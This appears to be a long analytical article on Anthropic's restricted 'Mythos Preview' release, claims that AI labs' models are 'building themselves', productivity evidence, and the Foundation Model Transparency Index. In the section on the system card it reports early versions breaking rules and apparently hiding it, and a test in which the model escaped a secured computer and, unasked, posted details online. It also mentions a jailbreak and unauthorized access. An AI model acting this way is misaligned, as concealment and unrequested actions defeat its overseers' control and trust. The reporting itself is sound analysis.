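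- **Staged release:** the developer plans to reach the general public and gets there in steps, by widening the audience or by putting out weaker versions first.
- **Internal use:** only the developer's own staff can use the model.
- **Secret model:** the developer has not disclosed that the model exists. Outsiders may still be using it if they have agreed to keep quiet.

The table applies these definitions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

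| Case | Who could use it | Did the public know about it? | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2, February to November 2019 | OpenAI and some researchers | Yes | Staged |
| Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026 | Anthropic staff and some outside testers | Not at first | Internal use, then a secret restricted release |
| Mythos Preview from April 7, 2026 | More than 50 organisations | Yes | Restricted |
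| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Security professionals vetted by OpenAI | Yes | Restricted, alongside a public model |

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the usual precedent for withholding Mythos. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full one in November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 "at first not being released for public use at all". That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, since anybody could download the smallest GPT-2 on the first day. He is right about the bigger difference, that OpenAI worried in general about what people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic already had specific exploits.

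Mythos Preview went through several of these arrangements in six weeks. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24. Scorah and Petras (2026) noted in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that some outside partners then had the model for several weeks before the April 7 announcement, and that the public first heard of it from a Fortune report.

The April arrangement is harder to classify as restricted or staged. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so the release of that model was restricted. But it was also an early stage in releasing that level of ability, because Anthropic's "eventual goal" was for ordinary users to have "Mythos-class models" once the company had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

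OpenAI, by contrast, releases its ordinary model to the public and restricts only a variant meant for security professionals, who must pass vetting to use it. Anthropic later moved towards the same system. On October 6 it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access and transferred the Glasswing members into one of them. The programme lets qualifying security professionals use Anthropic's most capable models with less blocking.

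### Withholding a model and withholding information

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but published a system card of about 245 pages, the first it had written for a model it wasn't making generally available. Wide release doesn't guarantee this kind of disclosure, since a company can sell a model to everyone and explain almost nothing about it.

In the card, Anthropic described early versions of the model breaking rules and then apparently trying to hide it, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In another test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, went on obscure public websites and posted details of what it had done. The posts worried Anthropic. Scorah and Petras wrote that the model had sent the researcher an "unsolicited email", but the email was the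 message the simulated user had asked for.

The card also covers the biological, chemical and hacking tests, the internal review before staff could use the model, and an assessment of whether the model might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic corrected the card the next day. One error was a quotation from Opus 4.6 that had been attributed to Mythos Preview.

The card gives much less detail about how Anthropic made the model. It describes the training data in about a page, most of which covers the company's web crawler. It mentions public web pages, "public and private datasets" and text generated by other models, but it doesn't name the datasets or give their size. The section on training also omits the amount of computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns) and the design of the network. Anthropic attributed the jump in ability to advances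 by its human researchers, and it told outside reviewers more about those advances than it told the public.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. That reason doesn't apply to the training details, since knowing how much computing power went into Mythos Preview wouldn't help anyone exploit a flaw in OpenBSD. Withholding those looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as still undisclosed two months later, when Anthropic released the next models in the series.

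### Caution, capacity or publicity

Not everyone accepted Anthropic's explanation. Axios (2026) reported on April 23 that Altman had accused the company of "fear-based marketing" in a podcast that month. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic did not have enough computers to offer such a large model to everybody.

The capacity explanation has some circumstantial support. The same Axios newsletter described a "capacity crunch" at Anthropic, with tighter usage limits and periodic outages. Mythos Preview was also priced at two and a half times as much as Claude Fable 5, the similar model that Anthropic began selling in June. This suggests that Mythos Preview took a lot of computing power to run, although its price may not reflect its running cost. The $100 million in free credits is weak evidence against the capacity explanation, because it was only about 4% of Anthropic's sales every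 four weeks.

However, a shortage of computers doesn't explain why Anthropic's terms let partners use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that was just short of capacity could have raised the price or rationed the model among all its customers, and it would have had no reason to care whether a bank used it to look for bugs or to write reports. Anthropic also built filters against dangerous requests before it sold a similar model to the public, which would not have been necessary if capacity had been the only problem.

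The publicity explanation is harder to dismiss because it can be true alongside the others. Anthropic was heading for a share sale, and the announcement made its model famous. The announcement also highlighted the number of vulnerabilities found, which outsiders could not check. But Altman is a poor witness because he runs Anthropic's main competitor, and that same week OpenAI was briefing federal agencies, state governments and allied countries on its own cybersecurity product. In *mythos*, published on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis (2026) placed the announcement somewhere between the "greatest marketing hype ever" and an appropriate level of caution, and reported that people in the industry considered the tool good but "not magical".

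Caution best explains the decision not to release Mythos Preview. The British tests and Epoch's analysis both show that the model had the ability Anthropic worried about, and the restrictions closely match that worry. The capacity shortage probably meant Anthropic gave up less by waiting. A desire for publicity may explain why Anthropic announced the model so prominently when hardly anyone could use it.

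### Outsiders had access from the first day

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, despite its restricted release. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside suppliers.

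Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group had reportedly found the model by guessing where it was. The title's word "leaked" is too strong, because the reports describe people using the model on somebody else's systems, not copying it.

The access was still a serious failure. Anthropic had chosen not to block hacking requests in this version, so that defenders could work freely, and relied on vetting and monitoring instead. Anyone who got past the vetting could therefore use the model without that block. Anthropic said it was looking into a report, which suggests that its monitoring had not caught the group in two weeks. There is no sign that the group did any damage, but that was due more to its members' intentions than to Anthropic's controls.

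### Whether others did the same

VandeHei and Allen were correct at the time that no regulator had forced Anthropic to hold Mythos back. On March 20, the White House had published a framework that aimed to leave AI companies largely free of regulation, as GZERO Media noted after the announcement. Anthropic had discussed the model with officials but made the decision itself.

That account of how such decisions worked was no longer complete 44 days after the column. Anthropic had released two successors on June 9, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, such as switching users to an older model if a request looked dangerous. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and explicitly approved its release.

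Then Amazon gave officials a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Axios (2026), citing a source at Anthropic, reported that on Friday, June 12, the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and placed them under export controls. Anthropic argued the jailbreak was simple and would also work on other companies' models. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter asking for the decision to be reversed. Officials claimed Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

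They were partly right to worry that other companies might not hold back. Logan Graham, of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had expected rivals to release something similar within six to 18 months. By mid-May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which was close to an early version of Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, though Epoch found it well behind the version Anthropic's partners received. Some sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release.

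Axios reported that OpenAI was more careful with GPT-5.6, but only after the White House asked it to delay the broad launch, which it then carried out in stages. By July 10, the government had approved both companies' latest models before their wide release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described this as unthinkable just months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just under five months after the Mythos announcement.

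Anthropic itself put a Mythos-class model on general sale nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold the first one. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wrote in the system card for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in hacking tests. Within about six months, then, the public could use a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld, and safety depended on how well filters blocked its most dangerous abilities.

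### The November pause and the models kept inside

By November, Anthropic no longer thought its filters were good enough for its upcoming models. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improved. Anthropic had set a similar condition in April, but this one applied to future models as a group. Amodei also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, which is a separate measure because a company can keep building better models without releasing them.

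Six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

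That would leave the public knowing much less than it did about Mythos Preview. In April, outsiders had a system card, published results from a government institute and accounts from some of the organisations that had used the model. Most of what they knew about the models in the November report came from employees who had spoken to a news outlet.

OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its experience with Mythos Preview supports that. Before letting staff use the model widely in February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Some of the worst behaviour in the system card came from versions already in use inside the company.

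## AI-written code and the claim that AI is building AI

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use their companies' models to write software, including the software that trains the next model. The Axios column refers to this work in its third fact, where it reports that both companies say their most powerful coding models "are now building themselves".

That phrase could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

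| Claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of a lab's code | Records of how many of the lines a company adopts came from AI |
| AI speeds up the lab's staff | A trial that randomly decides which tasks people do with AI, then compares time and quality |
| AI leads research | Records of who chose the questions, designed the experiments and judged the results, and of how good those decisions were |
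| AI improves itself without people | A model that plans, trains and tests a better successor, which then does the same, at a pace that holds up when people step back |

The claim in the bottom row is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says of it, "We are not there yet".

Even if AI writes a very high share of the code, engineers aren't necessarily getting more done. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day reaches a 90% AI share if AI takes over 90 of those lines, which leaves output unchanged. The share is also 90% if the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900, but output is then ten times higher.

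### Where the column's statements came from

Cherny made his remark on X, replying to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He was mostly describing his own work. He had not edited code by hand for more than two months, and the day before he had submitted 22 sets of changes, all written by Claude. He then added that the share of AI-written code in the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%". But *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. Axios printed Cherny's number without the spokesperson's, although both had appeared in Nolan's article three months earlier.

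The OpenAI researcher posts anonymously on X as "roon". When asked how much of his coding AI did, he wrote, "100%, I don't write code anymore." Axios presented this as proof that the same pattern holds at OpenAI, but one person's habits are weak evidence for that.

Anthropic wrote "We build Claude with Claude" in its February 5, 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.6. It explained that its engineers use Claude Code every day and try each new model on their own work first. In context, the company is recommending its product by saying that its own staff rely on it.

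On the same day in February, OpenAI came closer to the column's wording when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and called it "instrumental in creating itself", because the team had used early versions to debug the training, manage the launch and interpret test results. A week later, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) shortened this to "helped train itself", which is fair. It also said that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, "built itself, too", which is wrong. Cherny had told Nolan that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. By the end of April, the claim about OpenAI had also lost the word "helped".

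The column also cited two forecasts, one from each company. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to have a true automated AI researcher, able to carry out large research projects by itself, by March 2028. Altman wrote that the company might "totally fail" to meet the target.

The phrase "ultimate risk" comes from an interview that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, gave to The Guardian in December 2025. Kaplan expected that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought this could bring enormous benefits or be the moment when humans lost control, since nobody could know where the process would lead.

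Three weeks before the column, Anthropic had also given a much more careful answer in the system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in a note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the acceleration from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress and was mostly in engineering work, with much less in research judgement. Axios relied on looser statements, all of which people at the two companies had first made before the column's 60 days began.

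### How Anthropic's code figures grew

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Anthropic counted the merged lines that it could trace to Claude. The true share was probably higher, because the count missed some of Claude's work and other software had generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders had been giving estimates of 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

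The newest figures come from Anthropic's October prospectus. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The table lists these figures beside earlier ones, including two quarterly figures from Kwa.

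| Quarter | Share of code written by AI | Code per person per day, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | – | 2.5 times |
| Q1 2026 | 70% to 90% (January) | 5.8 times |
| Q2 2026 | Above 80% (May) | 8 times |
| Q3 2026 | Above 90% (September) | Above 45 times |

Code per engineer grew more than fivefold in the third quarter, which is strange because it had grown by less than half in the quarter before. Anthropic may have counted differently, since the June essay covers merged lines and the prospectus refers to contributions. If the numbers are comparable, readers can now learn little from the AI-written share, because it can't rise above 100%. It moved by around ten percentage points while the volume of code rose sharply.

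The two September-quarter figures also look odd together. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have been typing more than before, so either the true share is well above 90% or other automated tools produced much of the rest.

Anthropic warned in June that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstated the productivity gain. That caution applies even more strongly to the figure of 45.

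### Trials of developer productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how AI affected their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount answers like these. In METR's first randomised trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It concluded in May that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

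The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and the tasks they could use AI for were chosen at random. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
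|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped. METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than the trial measured, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks that prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to participate.

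METR called the data unreliable and began redesigning the study. It is still the best experimental evidence here, but it comes from open-source developers using 2025 tools, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a fourfold gain among Anthropic's researchers in 2026.

Faster work isn't always more valuable, either. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value to the respondent's team. The speed figure can be too high because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Kwa notes that respondents reported working about twice as fast on average, which is half of what Anthropic's staff reported.

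### Why code can grow faster than progress

A ten-day research project might include four days of coding and six days of choosing what to test, waiting for experiments to run, checking results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 0.4 days and the whole project takes 6.4 days, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

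overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if coding were instant, the other six days of work would remain, so the project would go at most 1.7 times faster. Small gains elsewhere would then matter much more than better coding. If AI also made those six days of work 1.3 times faster, the project would take about five days, and the overall pace would double.

Anthropic met this problem when its staff produced more code and human review became a bottleneck. In June, in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), Cherny said that several Claude agents now review code together and "catch pretty much every bug". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own finding, published the same month, that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

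People do more of a task when AI makes it easier, but Amdahl's law assumes a fixed workload. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they shouldn't count as four years of progress, because nobody would have spent four years on them. Kwa gives less impressive examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

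Kwa also tried to estimate how much more research an engineer gets done when code output rises eightfold. He used a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. This is higher than Amdahl's law would suggest because Kwa assumes that researchers write more code only as long as it is worth their time. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

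Kwa is less sure about the eightfold figure. AI often uses more lines of code to do the same thing, and in METR's first trial the central estimate was 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, reduces the gain to about twofold. He settled on 2.5 times as a reasonable estimate, though he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

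A company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done still won't progress 2.5 times as fast, since experiments need computing power as well as people. The size of this gap is one of the main disagreements in the debate. One formula that Kwa cites implies that researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a guess of about five times. Anthropic held in April that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood took that to mean researchers would have to become about 40 times as productive, and was very sceptical.

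### How much research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate. The ratings may be too generous about what counts as leading a project, and nobody outside the company has published a check. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like this one. Until they report, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, because a consistent bias would affect both months. The rise could still be wrong if the rating models changed in between.

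Other evidence from Anthropic fits with AI having a large but partial role. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

The June essay includes a test of research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then picked the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's choice. At these moments, it picked Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it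 picked the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Claude did far better in an experiment where people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The problem was how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of a known performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents designed all its own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

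When the column appeared, Claude was not leading research in any important sense. By the autumn it was leading some, most clearly where success is easy to score.

### Did progress speed up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

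METR's main result is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer.

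The estimate comes from an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that different ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

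If both numbers are right, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is a big effect, and it counts against the company's April view that a doubling was an order of magnitude away, but it is far smaller than the 45-fold rise in code. Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives 6.7 times as much research per person, and the conversion he cites turns that into an overall pace about 2.8 times the old one. Progress was slower than that, so many of the additional lines were probably worth much less than the ones engineers wrote in 2024.

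Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

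A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes. That figure and Anthropic's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. If an engineer asks for a change and AI writes every line of it, the change counts as AI-written in Anthropic's figure and would also count as human-steered in Google's.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was using the term for AI that helps people build its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them without people. Even so, a "major factor" is more than one would expect from October's report. Things may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been speaking loosely in an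 interview. The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on measurements.

### An early sign or a measure of typing

Sceptics think the share of code written by AI mostly measures who types it. Redwood Research had argued that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Google DeepMind's October report is the best evidence for this view. If AI can write most of a leading lab's code without visibly changing its rate of progress, the share by itself predicts very little.

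The opposing argument is that coding was only the first part of AI research to be automated, and that running experiments and choosing them will follow. Anthropic wrote in June that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if AI never learned to choose experiments well, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

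Mowshowitz (2026) takes the argument furthest in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027. Such extrapolations are hard to trust because the rise from under 1% to 26% may have come from the projects that were easiest to hand over, and the remaining ones could take much longer.

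AI progress will keep accelerating if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to make the next one come at least as quickly, even as new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, AI will give a one-off boost, perhaps a large one, and the pace will settle at a higher level. A code share of 90% is compatible with both outcomes. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year is better evidence, and it is a reason to take the possibility of continued acceleration seriously well before AI research runs without people.

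The code share was therefore a poor measure of what worried Axios, though the worry looks more reasonable in December than it did in April. Models were not building themselves when the column appeared and still aren't in the full sense. But within about six months, outside investigators found that AI was probably responsible for most of a rough doubling in one lab's pace.

Outsiders can't examine the strongest part of that case. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR got much better access than the public, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it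 did this because the details could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge the forecasts.

In its August risk report, Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the published version that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code. Anthropic also stated there that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

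The difference matters because Anthropic had tied its early warning threshold to this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible way to describe 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

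## How the transparency index works and why it fell from 58 to 40

VandeHei and Allen supported their claim that AI companies were becoming less transparent with one statistic, the fall in the average Foundation Model Transparency Index score from 58 to 40. The index covers companies that develop foundation models, which are large AI models, such as Claude, that people can adapt to many tasks. Several well-known companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

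Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported the lower figure of 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* on December 9, 2025, more than four months before the column. They scored each company on its main model as of May 2025 and finished discussing the draft scores with the companies in September. Anthropic's score therefore covers Claude 4, not Mythos Preview.

Stanford does not seem to have published a 2026 edition by November. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026.

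### Who runs the index and what they ask

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT created the index in 2023, and a Berkeley researcher led the 2025 paper. An advisory board, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, comments on the method. The two Stanford centres that house the project have partnerships with Google and IBM, the company that came first in 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

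The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each "yes" earns one point. They sort the indicators into three groups, ranging from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it.

| Group | Indicators | Main subjects | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, data workers, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 (27%) |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, access, abilities, risks, safety measures, release | 13.8 (46%) |
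| Downstream | 36 | Who uses the model and for what, rules of use, monitoring, accountability | 17.8 (49%) |

Every indicator has the same weight, so a subject's influence on the score depends on how many indicators cover it. A company can earn up to 12 points on how it acquired its training data, up to five on the model's risks, and one for having a public policy to protect whistleblowers.

### How a company gets its score

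In April 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions. Companies had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. Seven companies sent a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer.

The researchers wrote the reports themselves for another six companies they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They used only what each company had published, such as its website, system cards and research papers. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched the same sources. For each company, it found information that people had missed on about 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on about eight. People checked its findings and decided all the scores.

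The other companies they contacted were not scored, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy. Another thought this type of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Two researchers then scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team sent each company its draft scores and the reasons for them, even if the company had not written a report. Companies had a week to reply and could point to a document the researchers had overlooked, explain an unclear answer or disclose something new. Many had long email exchanges or online meetings with the team.

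At this stage, companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the exercise.

### Three of Anthropic's answers

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company's answer, the score and the reason for the score. Three of the indicators on training data show how strict the scoring is.

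To earn the point for crawling, a developer that collects web pages automatically must name the program it uses and explain how websites can opt out. Anthropic earned the point because it names its program, ClaudeBot, and explains how ClaudeBot follows robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages such programs should leave alone.

The data size indicator requires a developer to disclose how much data it trained the model on, with separate figures for text, images and other types. One significant figure is enough, such as "4 trillion tokens" for text. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property, and it got no point. It gave this answer on 27 of the 100 indicators.

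To earn the point for data laborer practices, a developer must disclose what it pays the people who produce its training data, which countries most of them work in, and what protections they have. Anthropic had published detailed wellbeing standards for these workers but not their pay, and it got no point because the index doesn't award half points.

A developer can also earn the point for the last of these by disclosing that it is not aware of its data workers' conditions, so a company that knows nothing about them can outscore one that publishes its protections but not the pay. The researchers introduced exceptions of this kind in 2025, after companies told them that suppliers held some of the information.

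The scoring is strict because vague answers are easy to write. Anthropic received no credit for stating that its data cleaning used several methods, "including deduplication and classification", partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

### What critics object to

The most detailed published criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), appeared days after the first edition. It was written for EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models openly, and argued that the weighting overemphasized things a company could easily fix on paper without really changing. EleutherAI also accused the index's researchers of factual errors, bias against open models and not engaging with reasonable criticism. It rescored BLOOMZ, an open model, from 53 to 85.

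EleutherAI is not a neutral judge of open models, but a 32-point gap for the same model is larger than Meta's fall from 2024 to 2025. Scores in the first edition clearly depended heavily on how people interpreted the questions and answers.

The researchers have addressed part of this criticism. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Since 2025 it has had to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for tests that outsiders can repeat, a company must now publish the code and prompts. Lambert, one of the critics, reviewed the new indicators before the researchers used them.

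The 2025 index kept the equal weights, so the name of a web crawler still counts for as much as the amount of computing power used in training. Changing the weights would have little effect on the industry average, which would still be about 41 if each of the three groups counted for a third of the score. It would have more effect on a company like Anthropic, which earned at most three of the 34 upstream points and would gain or lose a lot if that group were weighted differently.

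The researchers score what a company discloses, without investigating whether it is true or whether the company behaves well. IBM's score of 95 means that it answered almost all the questions, not that its model is safer than Claude. The researchers count only official sources, so a newspaper report that contradicted an answer would not change the score. They publish every answer with its sources and the reason for its score, so other people can look for false answers.

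### The scores in 2025

The table gives all thirteen companies in order, with their 2024 scores where they had one.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change | 2025 report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
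| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | – | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
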